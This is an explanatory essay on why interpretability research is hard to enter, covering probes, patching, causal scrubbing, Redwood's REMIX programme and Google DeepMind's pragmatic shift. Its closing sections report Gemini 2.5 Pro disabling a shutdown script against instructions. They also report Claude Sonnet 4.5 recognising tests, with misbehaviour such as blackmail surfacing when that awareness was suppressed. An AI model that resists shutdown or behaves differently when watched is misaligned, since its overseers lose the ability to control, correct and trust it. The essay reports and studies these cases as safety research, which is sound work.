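# Why interpretability research is hard to enter: unclear goals, false findings and tests with known answers

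## What interpretability research tries to do, and why its results are hard to grade

Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. It is needed because nobody writes the rules by which a finished network turns an input into an output. Developers choose only the network's architecture, data and training objective. A language model begins with random parameters, the numbers that describe the connections inside it, and a training procedure adjusts them slightly over trillions of attempts at predicting the next word. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares this to growing tomatoes, since a gardener can water a plant and weed around it and still have no idea how it works.

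Researchers with access to a model can read every parameter and record what each part does on any input. Neuroscientists can't do anything comparable with a brain. But these billions of numbers don't by themselves explain how the model produces its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the internal parts and steps that produce a behaviour. This is a working definition, since people in the field use the term inconsistently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, adds that the work must engage with the model's internals and make causal claims that rest on interventions.

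Some people do interpretability research simply out of curiosity. Many are motivated by safety. A model might pass a behavioural test only because it has learned to recognise tests, and its outputs alone may not show this.

### The basic tools, on one sentence

The natural next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, gets sentences of this kind right about 80% of the time, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The task suits research because the right answer is a single word and researchers can vary the names, places and objects.

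As the model processes the sentence, each internal component outputs numbers called activations, which change from one sentence to the next while the parameters stay fixed. A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents in its activations. In this sentence, one candidate is "the name John has already appeared". Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features as directions in the space of activations, which are patterns across many neurons. A popular way to look for these directions is with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

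Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model holds information about which name the sentence repeats. She can collect activations from a few thousand such sentences, label each one, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on them. If the probe guesses correctly on new sentences, the activations contain the information, but this correlation doesn't show that the model uses the information to produce its answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main weaknesses of probing.

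To find out about use, she has to interfere. In activation patching she runs the model on a second sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". She records the activation of one component, inserts it at the same place in the run on the original sentence, and lets the rest of the computation continue. Let M be the margin by which the model favours "Mary" over "John". The effect of the component is then

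M(original run) − M(patched run)

If the margin was 3 and falls to −1, the effect is 4, and replacing one activation has flipped the answer. But patching only reveals what differs between the two sentences. Both call for a person's name, so it doesn't reveal the parts of the model that make the answer a name rather than a word like "charity" or "the". Sharkey and colleagues make the same point with capitals. Swapping activations between a prompt about France and one about Italy shows what makes the model answer Paris rather than Rome, but not why the answer is a city.

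Ablation is a blunter method, in which the researcher sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average, and observes how the output changes. A large drop in performance suggests that the component mattered. A small drop is harder to interpret, because models can contain several clusters of components that do the same job. Quanta Magazine also describes cases in which other components took over the function of the one researchers had switched off.

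A researcher who has run enough of these experiments can propose a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out the behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed one for the John and Mary task. It has 26 attention heads (components that move information from one position in the text to another), grouped into 7 main classes. "Name-mover heads" output the right name, and "S-inhibition heads" suppress the wrong one, which is the subject of the sentence.

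Two tests then bear on whether the circuit is responsible for the behaviour. If it is necessary, ablating it should ruin performance. If it is sufficient, performance should survive when the researcher leaves the circuit alone and replaces the activations of everything outside it. Barez and colleagues write these as ratios, with M averaged over many sentences:

necessity = 1 − M(circuit ablated) / M(intact model)

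sufficiency = M(everything else replaced) / M(intact model)

An ideal circuit would score 1 on both measures and be small. Barez and colleagues report that real circuits rarely meet all three criteria, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

### No score for understanding

Whether anybody understands how GPT-2 small finishes the sentence depends on what understanding requires. Sharkey and colleagues define it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. They divide the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. Interpretability differs from the rest of machine learning in the checking step.

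Someone with a new idea for an image classifier can test it on pictures that people have already labelled and see what percentage it gets right. The researcher Zach Furman argues that almost no other science has this luxury. Because one public score exposes weak ideas, people in mainstream machine learning can work fast, with thin statistics, and still converge on methods that work. Interpretability has no such score for how well a network's internals are understood, so researchers who bring these fast habits to it lack the test that would expose their weak ideas.

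Furman bases his argument on the field's history. Saliency maps (heat maps of the pixels or words that most influenced an output), studies of single neurons, and sparse autoencoders each drew enthusiasm, then stalled when follow-up work found that much of the insight was noise, was easy to fake, or held only in hand-picked settings. He concedes that this is a bit harsh and that sparse autoencoders may still have promise. But he worries that the cycle amounts to negative progress, since people spend their time refuting results they had hoped to build on. Researchers have no outside benchmark to catch their mistakes, so they have to build their own safeguards. He wants them to ask, before publishing, where they might be fooling themselves and which concrete test would reveal it. He also suggests borrowing general standards from physics or neuroscience, but leaves the details open.

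Benchmarks are somewhat less reliable than this contrast suggests. Barez and colleagues point out that test questions leak into training data, scores reach the ceiling long before models have the ability that people care about, and models find shortcuts to the right answers. But even a leaky test compares outputs with known answers, so a weaker contrast with interpretability remains. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) also draw this contrast in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, describing the requirement to show gains on established benchmarks as "a forcing function interpretability lacks".

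Stephen Casper of MIT reached a similar conclusion in 2023 from an engineer's perspective. He calls evaluation the central problem of interpretability research because there is usually no ground truth, meaning no independently known account of how the network works, to check an interpretation against. Researchers then rely on intuition and treat hypotheses as conclusions. He argues that intuition favours mechanisms simple enough for a person to understand, which may not be the ones that matter for safety. Relying on it also encourages cherry-picking, which favours methods that do well in their best case, whereas a safety tool has to do well in the average or worst case.

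Casper gives the example of a neuron that seems to respond to dogs. A picture of what most excites the neuron suggests the idea that it detects dogs. Checking the neuron on some dog photographs adds little evidence, since it can correlate with dogs while doing something more complicated. Casper starts to take the claim seriously when someone ablates the neuron and tests what changes.

A numerical score is not enough either. Researchers tend to devise a new measure for each paper, so they can choose one that makes their technique look good, and some grade a method on the same quantity they trained it to optimise. As a rough sample, Casper looked up every paper at the 2021 NeurIPS conference with "interpretability" in its title. He found four and judged that none had an evaluation an engineer would find compelling. The sample is tiny and his standard is demanding, but the selection rule kept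 him from picking which papers to criticise.

Casper and Furman disagree about the remedy. Casper wants benchmarks built around useful tasks. He and his coauthors made one in which people used nine interpretability methods to identify triggers planted in networks. Even with the better methods, people picked the right trigger less than half the time on average. Furman values tests with known answers but doubts that researchers will ever trust one enough to relax. Orgad and colleagues are closer to Casper because they would judge interpretability work by whether it enables concrete decisions outside interpretability. They argue that the field lacks evaluation criteria more than it lacks methods.

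Usefulness is probably the best available test of an explanation, but an intervention can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Prediction, the other half of Sharkey and colleagues' definition, is also an awkward test, because the easiest way to predict what a network will do on a given input is to run it.

### Three difficulties that feed one another

People who complain about interpretability research often conflate three problems with different causes: the goal is undefined, false findings are easy to believe, and there is no clear way to tell whether a piece of work is correct or finished.

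Explainability has no agreed definition, so the literature survey in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) could identify explainability papers only by whether they claimed to study it. Within mechanistic work, researchers grade sparse autoencoders on how well they reconstruct activations, circuits on how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering vectors (directions added to activations to change the output) on how much they change the behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that people can use all three to steer a model, but the separate scores do not show which does it best. Even the leading teams have not settled on a goal, as Google DeepMind's change of direction shows.

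False findings would be easy to believe even if everyone agreed on the goal. Researchers often interpret a direction in activation space by looking for what the texts that activate it most have in common. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, a language model from Google, in which human annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the texts came from. They also cite work in which arbitrarily chosen directions yielded plausible explanations. People are good at finding a theme in ten sentences, whether or not the network uses it. Asma Ghandeharioun, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that many things "seem like they should definitely be true" but turn out not to be on a closer look.

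The John and Mary circuit is a fair test case for whether researchers can tell that an explanation is correct, because Wang and colleagues took unusual care with it. They graded it on faithfulness (whether it reproduces the model's behaviour), completeness (whether it includes all the parts that matter) and minimality (whether it includes only those parts). The scores supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

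More recent work casts doubt on the scores. The usual faithfulness test replaces the signals from outside the circuit, so the circuit's components operate under conditions that they would not meet in a normal run. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the test can therefore give a higher score to a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour less well than another of equal size. The paper reports such reversals in real automated searches for circuits. A misleading score is in some ways worse than none, because a search that optimises it may move away from the better circuit.

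Checklists make results somewhat easier to grade. An auditing tool in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) checks a claimed circuit for, among other things, evidence of necessity and sufficiency, results on held-out data, comparison with null baselines, and stability across random seeds. A toy explanation of the John and Mary circuit passed most of the checks but failed those on repeated starts and on tie-breaking during the search. Readers still have to judge whether that makes the explanation nearly right or unproven. Barez and colleagues leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth, and without one, better measurement won't produce a final grade.

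Each of these problems makes the others worse. Without an agreed goal, nobody can write a test for whether a piece of work has succeeded, and researchers can choose their measure of success after seeing the results. Without such a test, attractive false findings survive and other people build on them. After enough of these findings turn out to be wrong, researchers disagree about what the field has learned, which makes it harder to agree on what to aim for next. But solving one problem would not solve the rest. A team with a precise goal, such as detecting when a model is lying, could still be misled by a probe that actually detects something else, like the topic of the conversation.

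Researchers in the field already know about these problems. Sharkey and colleagues, about thirty researchers from many of the main groups, wrote in 2025 that mixing up hypotheses with conclusions had "regrettably been commonplace". In a 2026 review, Barez and colleagues call the lack of standardised evaluation a persistent challenge. Their complaints include cherry-picked examples, missing comparisons with simple baselines such as random activations, and a habit of rewarding persuasive explanations over faithful ones. They propose a common framework for evaluation, but say that turning it into shared benchmarks remains an open problem.

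Interpretability results are hardest for beginners to judge. In most of machine learning, a beginner's bad idea gets a bad score, perhaps the same afternoon, and the beginner learns from it. But a beginner who trains a probe can get high accuracy and a convincing plot whether or not the network uses what the probe found. An experienced researcher might suspect that the plot is too clean, or remember a similar result that didn't hold up when someone repeated the analysis on a network with random weights. Researchers develop that judgment by finding out they were wrong, which can take years in interpretability. Until then, beginners have to rely on a mentor or on other people's lists of what to check. This is an inference from how the feedback works, and nobody has measured it. Experience is also an imperfect defence, since the false findings in the reviews come from published research.

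## How newcomers are trained: Redwood's REMIX programme and Neel Nanda's guide

Beginners who can't yet tell a real finding from a false one need a substitute for experience. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group in Berkeley, tried to give them a formal test they had to apply to every serious result. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, advises beginners to do many short projects, distrust their own results and find a mentor if they can.

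### Explaining behaviours in parallel

Redwood ran REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, in the winter of 2022–23. It planned to take 30 to 50 people for at least a month each, mostly in December and January, and to pay for their housing, travel and time. Applicants had to be comfortable with Python and linear algebra but didn't need experience in interpretability. Redwood was particularly keen on people who had done empirical science in any field, including economics and biology, because the work would mostly involve designing experiments and making sense of the results. Applicants didn't need a research plan, since staff would direct the research by default.

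The first week had a set curriculum, with participants programming in pairs. On Monday they would learn to use Redwood's software for intervening on a network. On Tuesday they would reproduce known results about induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. On Wednesday they would test those results with causal scrubbing, Redwood's new method. On Thursday they would study a small network that checks brackets, and on Friday the John and Mary circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found at Redwood. After that, small groups would try to explain other behaviours, probably in GPT-2 small, and criticise one another's findings.

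Redwood wanted to explain more model behaviours, partly to learn whether different models do the same thing in similar ways. It also wanted to find people to hire and to practise running a large joint project. Until then it had doubted that many people could usefully do this research in parallel, because there was no clear standard of evidence for a proposed explanation and the results would probably be unreliable. Redwood hoped that causal scrubbing would provide that standard. Participants could explore with any technique, but had to test any serious result with causal scrubbing before submitting it for internal review.

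### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Ablating parts of a network can show that they matter, but not that an explanation of what they do is correct. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* instead tests changes that should make no difference if the explanation is correct. If a part of the network carries only one piece of information, a researcher should be able to replace its activation with one from any other input that shares that information, without changing how the network behaves.

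Redwood's bracket network, for example, classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has as many opening as closing brackets, and the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right. Suppose a researcher thinks separate parts of the network check these two conditions and the network then combines the results.

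1. She writes the hypothesis as a graph. One node stands for "the counts match", another for "no bracket closes too early", and both feed a third node, the verdict. She assigns each node to the part of the network that she thinks computes it.
2. She takes an input such as "(())", which passes both checks. If her hypothesis is right, the counting part should work equally well with an activation from any other string whose counts match. The algorithm picks one at random, perhaps "))((". For the part that checks the order, it picks another string in which no bracket closes too early, perhaps "(()". Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get activations from any string at all.
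3. The network completes its computation with these borrowed activations. Both donor strings are unbalanced, but the hypothesis predicts that the network will still answer "balanced", because each part reports a pass.
4. The algorithm repeats this for many inputs and measures how well the answers fit the original strings.

The researcher can also make claims about how the counting part arrives at its answer. The algorithm then swaps activations further back in the network too, so a more detailed hypothesis can fail in more ways. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the method as a quantitative test of what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it.

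The score depends on the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions that is lower when the network does better. Let L(model) be the average loss of the intact network, L(scrubbed) the loss after the swaps, and L(random) the loss when someone shuffles the network's answers so that they no longer correspond to the inputs. Then

share of loss recovered = (L(random) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(random) − L(model))

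If the loss is 0.2 for the intact network, 2.2 for the shuffled answers and 0.6 for the scrubbed network, the share is (2.2 − 0.6) / (2.2 − 0.2), or 80%. A hypothesis would score 100% if scrubbing preserved the behaviour perfectly, and about 0% if scrubbing destroyed all connection between input and answer.

On the bracket network, Redwood's broad claims about which parts did what recovered 88–93% of the loss. The most detailed version of the explanation recovered 72%, but the scrubbed network then had a loss of 1.22. This is higher than the 0.573 loss of a program that ignores its input and always gives a 26% chance of "balanced", which is the share of balanced strings in the dataset.

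The score can hide this because the network is very confident, and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Shuffling its answers therefore produces a very high loss, which makes almost anything else look good by comparison. If the intact network's loss was close to zero, the figures imply a loss of about 4.4 for the shuffled answers. On that scale the constant guess would score roughly 87%, nearly as much as the weaker of the broad claims. Redwood's researchers replied that the 72% explanation still meant something, since a network can keep much of the right information and still have a high loss because it is overconfident. They suggested rescaling the scrubbed outputs before comparing them. That's a reasonable defence, but it means readers can't interpret the percentage without knowing how confident the network was and how well a trivial guess would do.

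The test has other weaknesses. Redwood acknowledged from the start that it can reject a hypothesis but can't confirm one. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* points out that it can't distinguish between hypotheses that give the same output for every input. Suppose someone claims that a network sorts a list by quicksort, but draws the whole sorting step as a single node. The claim will pass the test even if the network uses mergesort, which gives the same result by a different procedure. A reply to the post notes that the test would catch the error if the researcher broke quicksort into its intermediate steps. Both sides agree on this, so the practical danger is that a researcher with an obvious algorithm in mind may not notice that she has tested only its output. The average loss can also hide changes that cancel out, when the scrubbed network does better on some inputs and worse on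 others. Looking at the loss on individual inputs helps.

Causal scrubbing is still useful for a beginner despite these problems, because she has to write down what she thinks each part does, precisely enough for a computer to look for a contradiction. But she can be misled if she treats the percentage as a mark out of 100. Geiger (2025) has since unified causal scrubbing, activation patching and several related methods in one mathematical theory of causal explanation.

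### Why Redwood left

In the announcement of REMIX, Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, warned that the group had picked behaviours it expected to be easy to explain. He called this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. He suspected the John and Mary task was an exception and that models mostly work through huge numbers of correlations and rules of thumb. He still thought more examples were worth having, though perhaps not after another ten or so projects.

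By late 2022, Redwood's staff had used causal scrubbing to test a variety of explanations researchers had offered over the years. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that the numbers were "pretty unimpressive", even for behaviours they had thought they understood. They also came to feel that the published literature had given them too optimistic an impression, though Greenblatt says they may have read it carelessly.

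Greenblatt's own research, most of it unpublished, suggested the same thing. He studied how language models with two to four layers decide whether the next word is "is" or "was", a behaviour he chose because it mattered to the models' performance, regardless of how easy it looked. He rewrote the models as a sum of terms, starting with the effects of single words and then adding combinations of two, three or more, and read a lot of web text to work out what the terms were doing. He found many small rules. For example, a capital letter slightly shifted the balance between the two words, and other terms partly cancelled shifts of this kind. He found no simple description that reproduced the model's statistics, short of training another model to do it.

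Greenblatt drew a lesson from this that applies to almost any beginner's project. If changing a component's activation changes the output as expected, the experiment has shown only that the component is part of the explanation. Many smaller mechanisms may together matter more. He complains that researchers often don't report what fraction of the effect their mechanism accounts for. His evidence comes from small models, some with unusual architectures, and he doubts that larger ones are much easier to understand.

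During the REMIX participants' week off in December 2022, Shlegeris wondered whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He and his colleagues went through the problems that knowledge of a model's internals might solve. For nearly every problem, they could think of an easier first project that didn't require human-readable explanations. In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for problems where access to the internals gives some advantage. It then moved to AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers.

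Shlegeris and Greenblatt agree that "not do interpretability" is a reasonable answer to the question of what they should have done in 2022. Shlegeris adds that they might have done it better by working like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many things, testing simple hypotheses by simple means and reporting what they saw. He still thinks interpretability research is worth doing, but for different reasons than Redwood had at the start.

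Almost all of this concerns the research direction rather than the trainees. Redwood Research's page about REMIX describes its aims and methods but lists no findings by participants. In 2023, critics outside Redwood reported, based on private conversations, that many of the projects had too little mentoring and failed in foreseeable ways. This is hearsay, though it is consistent with a plan to put dozens of newcomers to work at once. The only number about teaching in Redwood's announcement comes from an earlier machine learning bootcamp, whose participants gave an average of 9.2 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it to a friend. That rating doesn't show whether they learned to spot false results.

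### Nanda's three stages

Nanda published his guide in September 2025 for people who may be working alone. He thinks mechanistic interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone because good teaching material is free, many experiments need little computing power, and results come back fast. His main fear is that beginners will read for months without running anything. In an earlier guide, *Concrete steps to get started in transformer mechanistic interpretability*, he advised them to spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with the insides of models.

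In the new guide, Nanda allows at most a month (about 200 hours) for the basics. The beginner writes a small language model from scratch and learns to use patching, probes and sparse autoencoders. In one exercise, she collects a model's activations on 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones and subtracts one average from the other. She then adds the resulting direction to the activations while the model generates text, and uses another language model to rate how happy the text sounds.

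For the next two to four weeks she does throwaway projects of one to five days each. She might reproduce a published result and try it on a newer model, or investigate some odd behaviour. Nanda doesn't want her to worry about whether the idea is original or important. If she has learned nothing after two hours, she should try another approach, and after each project she should spend at least an hour working out what went wrong. She then moves on to sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint she drops the project unless it is going very well, so she only spends longer on projects that have already shown promise.

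This is close to the microscope style of research that Shlegeris wishes Redwood had tried. Nanda's approach puts less weight on complete explanations than REMIX, and he has given up on fully reverse-engineering a model. It also has no compulsory test, so Nanda relies on beginners to try to disprove their own results, and much of his guide is about how hard that is.

Nanda warns that feeling convinced of a hypothesis is very different from its being true. A good researcher's conviction carries some weight because she has tried hard to refute the idea and failed, but beginners haven't yet learned how to do that. They also tend to become convinced of a research direction before they are able to doubt a bad one. Nanda isn't too worried if this happens once or twice, because beginners learn from being sure that an idea will be wonderful and then finding out that it isn't.

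Nanda tells beginners to assume that any result is false until they have good reason to think otherwise, and warns that "Excitement is evidence of bullshit". For example, suppose a beginner tests 100 ideas, of which 10 are true, and her experiments support 9 of the true ones and 18 of the 90 false ones. Two thirds of her positive results are then false. If the ideas are more surprising and only 2 in 100 are true, more than nine in ten of her positive results are false, even though her experiments have the same error rates.

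Most of Nanda's remedies take little effort. He advises beginners to spend five minutes, with a timer, listing ways a hypothesis could be wrong before they test it. They should also record which predictions they made before seeing the data, include randomly chosen examples in the write-up, and compare their method with the simplest alternative, tuning both with equal effort. If a method is complicated, they should remove each component in turn to see whether it was needed. Nanda gives the example of RMU, a technique for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors believed it worked by using a meaningful direction in activation space. Follow-up work found that a random direction worked just as well, because the technique added a vector so large that it broke the model.

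Listing alternative hypotheses only helps if the list includes the right one. In *My research process*, Nanda says that researchers should usually assign most of their probability to "something I haven't thought of yet". He recommends asking other researchers for alternatives, especially a mentor.

### Fast feedback, slow feedback and mentors

Beginners in interpretability can get quick feedback, as Nanda claims, and still rarely find out when they are wrong, because the quick feedback covers only some research skills. He sorts these skills by how long it takes to learn whether you used them well. A beginner finds out within minutes or hours whether her code runs and what a single experiment shows. It takes days to learn whether she has understood a concept or is stuck, weeks to learn whether she chose the right experiment or should have abandoned the project, and months to learn whether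 her research ideas are good.

Nanda counts interpreting an experiment as a quick skill, except for one slow part, which is noticing when the results don't support the claim. A beginner may therefore run ten experiments a day without getting much better at judging what they prove.

Nanda uses "research taste" to mean the intuitions that let someone come up with good ideas and predict which ones will work. He advises beginners to ignore it at first and borrow someone else's, by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor. A mentor can also tell a student that she is asking the wrong question, or press her to drop a project that she would otherwise continue for another month. When Nanda began supervising people, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. He suggests that students repeat a mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask for corrections, so that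 they learn some of the judgement behind the mentor's conclusions. But he adds that many mentors aren't great researchers, or have taste that doesn't suit this field.

Shlegeris has an idea that might speed up the slow part without a mentor. If every English text in a set is about mathematics and every German text is about economics, a probe trained to separate the two groups could pick up on the language or the subject. Someone guesses which it will be, trains the probe, checks it on texts that break the pattern, and repeats this with a hundred other pairs of features. Greenblatt suggests turning this into a quiz with a score. They were discussing research they would like to see, so there are no results, but the exercise would give people quick, unambiguous feedback on their intuitions about models, which they seldom get now.

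### How novices fare in mentored programmes

The best-known of these programmes is MATS, in which people work full time for several months, write a paper and meet a more experienced researcher every week. Nanda wrote in 2025 that people in his own group who are completely new to mechanistic interpretability can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. This is a mentor's impression of students he chose from a pool of applicants, many of whom had done a trial project to get in, and he doesn't say how many tried and failed. Some novices can evidently get that far quickly, but he doesn't compare them with similar people who worked alone, so we can't tell how much of this is due to the mentoring.

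Publication is also a poor measure of whether newcomers have found something true. Nanda says he is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is "substantially false". He also cites an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which a second, independent committee would have rejected half of the papers the first had chosen for special attention. If reviewers disagree this much, an acceptance is weak evidence that a newcomer has learned to judge results.

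Nanda's own career is not a reliable guide for people starting now either, because they can't repeat its timing. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that his success was mostly luck. He joined when the field was tiny and growing fast, so a person could quickly become one of the most experienced people in it.

### What AI assistants change

Nanda thinks it is a mistake to learn the field without a language model. In his view, these models struggle to do better than experts but often do better than novices, which makes them useful tutors for novices. He was struck by how much better his MATS students were in early 2025 than six months earlier, and he credits a good part of the improvement to better AI help with code. This too is an impression, and the students may also have differed in other ways, or he may have become a better supervisor.

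AI assistants have clearly made code quicker to write. One of Neel Nanda's students took only a day to build a working AI agent that compares two models. But beginners can now also run experiments they don't understand. Nanda tells people to write their own code while they are learning a new tool and to use the assistant only as a tutor. If an assistant wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he wants the researcher to rewrite it by hand before publishing, in case a silly bug produced the result.

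Language models are less helpful as critics, because they tend to tell people what they want to hear. To get around this, Nanda suggests pretending that someone else did the work. A student might paste in her own argument, say that a friend wrote it, and ask for brutal honesty. He recommends this for checking whether she has understood a paper. He says that using it to find the flaw in a research result probably won't work but might help.

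An AI assistant can help a beginner produce clean code, a tidy plot and a fluent write-up as easily for a false finding as for a true one. Readers used to be able to tell from rough work that its author might be inexperienced, but that sign is now less reliable. There are probably more plausible but wrong write-ups as a result, though this is a prediction from what the tools do well and badly, and nobody seems to have measured it.

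Having an AI system do the interpretation as well doesn't obviously solve the problem. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of AI agents that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt and seeing whether the model's answer changes. The researchers then asked other agents to predict the results of these experiments. Agents with interpretability tools that read the model's activations predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript. The study didn't test human beginners, but its method would suit them too. Before trusting an explanation, a beginner can use it to predict how the model will respond to edited prompts, and compare her score with that of someone who has read only the transcript.

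## What counts as the goal: Google DeepMind's change of direction

A beginner who can test her explanations still has to decide what is worth explaining, and the most experienced people in the field disagree about that. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up its main goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's year-long change to working on chosen safety problems, with measurable tasks to show whether the work is making progress.

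### From complete explanations to chosen problems

Reverse-engineering a network means working back from its parameters to the algorithm they carry out, described in parts that a person can understand. Sharkey and colleagues, including Nanda, laid out a programme of this kind in January 2025. If it worked, someone could understand every part of a model and be certain that none of it was built to deceive. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the announcement, Nanda calls this a narrow idea of how interpretability could help.

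The team now aims to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The researchers will study a model's internals only when that helps. They say that this isn't really mechanistic interpretability any more, and that they don't much mind what people call it.

The team gives several reasons for the change. The first is disappointment with what they and others had achieved. Networks seem to pack more features into their activations than there are dimensions, so the features overlap. When a researcher disables one component, others may compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders leave part of every activation unexplained, and the team sees no sign that this remainder is going away. Meanwhile, the models have become harder to study. They write out long chains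 of reasoning, use software tools and choose words partly at random, so explaining how a model produces one word covers very little of what it does.

The Google DeepMind researchers now suspect that networks contain some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Greenblatt found something similar when he studied how small models choose between "is" and "was", and he took it as a reason for pessimism. The team is content to leave the tail unexplained and see how much it can do with the clear structure.

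Newer models also do things that safety researchers used to only theorise about, such as recognising when they are being tested or cheating on tasks, so people can now study these problems directly.

The last reason is that the team had relied on a misleading measure of progress. In early 2024 it kept improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations. Google DeepMind admits that nobody knew what a lower but still substantial error meant, or how low it had to be. The researchers learned more when they tried the autoencoders on practical tasks, where simpler methods often worked better.

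Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in September 2025, summarized Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead". The team takes a milder position in its announcement. It can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with enough time and money, and it wants that work to continue as one approach among several.

### A measurable stand-in for a distant goal

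The team's procedure starts with a "North Star", a goal that would clearly matter for safety if someone reached it, such as ensuring that future models don't behave differently when they are being tested. Nobody can measure progress on models that don't exist yet, so the researcher picks a proxy task that she can measure on a current model. She might take a model that behaves differently under test and try to remove the difference. Google DeepMind suggests checking a proxy by asking whether, if she succeeded at it, she would really believe that she had got closer to the North Star.

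She then tries the easiest methods first. She can change the prompt, read the model's written reasoning, train a probe, or add a steering vector. She can also write the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and see how the model continues. She develops a new method only if all of these fail, and then compares it with them.

The team followed this advice when investigating why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. While solving a series of maths problems at a computer terminal, the model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and guessed that two conflicting instructions had confused it. After they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything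 else, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

This took little effort and tested a prediction that could have failed. But it explains only the model they tested. According to Google DeepMind, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change of prompt.

Research can also start from curiosity, with the proxy task coming at the end. The team recommends that researchers explore for a period set in advance, then look for an objective test of what they found. In its own work it aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and it says the right length varies. If there is no such test, the researcher may extend the period once before moving on.

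Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin worked roughly this way when they studied what a language model learns from extra training in reasoning. They found that the reasoning model's next-word probabilities differed from the original model's mainly in a few places, such as the start of sentences beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. The original model could also reconsider fairly well if someone supplied the "Wait", which suggested that the training may have mostly taught the model when to do something it could already do. To test this, they let the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This proxy task tested their explanation, although it had no direct use in safety.

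### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment

The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model in September 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intend. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might have behaved well only when it recognised that it was being tested.

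Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested. Nanda describes the method as the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one along the lines of "you're in a test" and one along the lines of "you are talking to a real user". In symbols,

v = activation(test prompt) − activation(real-user prompt)

steered activation = original activation − c × v

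where c sets the strength of the change. The researchers subtracted the vector while the model worked through the tests again. By Google DeepMind's account, the model now misbehaved about 8% of the time.

Those two percentages are Google DeepMind's summary, and they make the experiment look simpler than it was. Anthropic's report on the model, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, gives separate results for honeypots (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave) and for longer conversations with an auditor. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model spoke much less about being tested after the intervention, but that misbehaviour rose only "in some cases". It also says the researchers suppressed features such as "fake or suspicious content", so they tried more than one vector. The 8% is best read as evidence that test awareness hid some misbehaviour,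 not as an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

The vector may also have done more than its name suggests. Google DeepMind raises the possibility that it also contained something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this, but it also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to commit blackmail, one of the kinds of misbehaviour in the tests. A researcher who kept trying vectors until misbehaviour appeared could therefore find it even if the model had no tendency to misbehave. She should choose the vector by how well it suppresses test awareness, and only then look at the misbehaviour. She should also try unrelated vectors of the same size, since a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, as happened with RMU.

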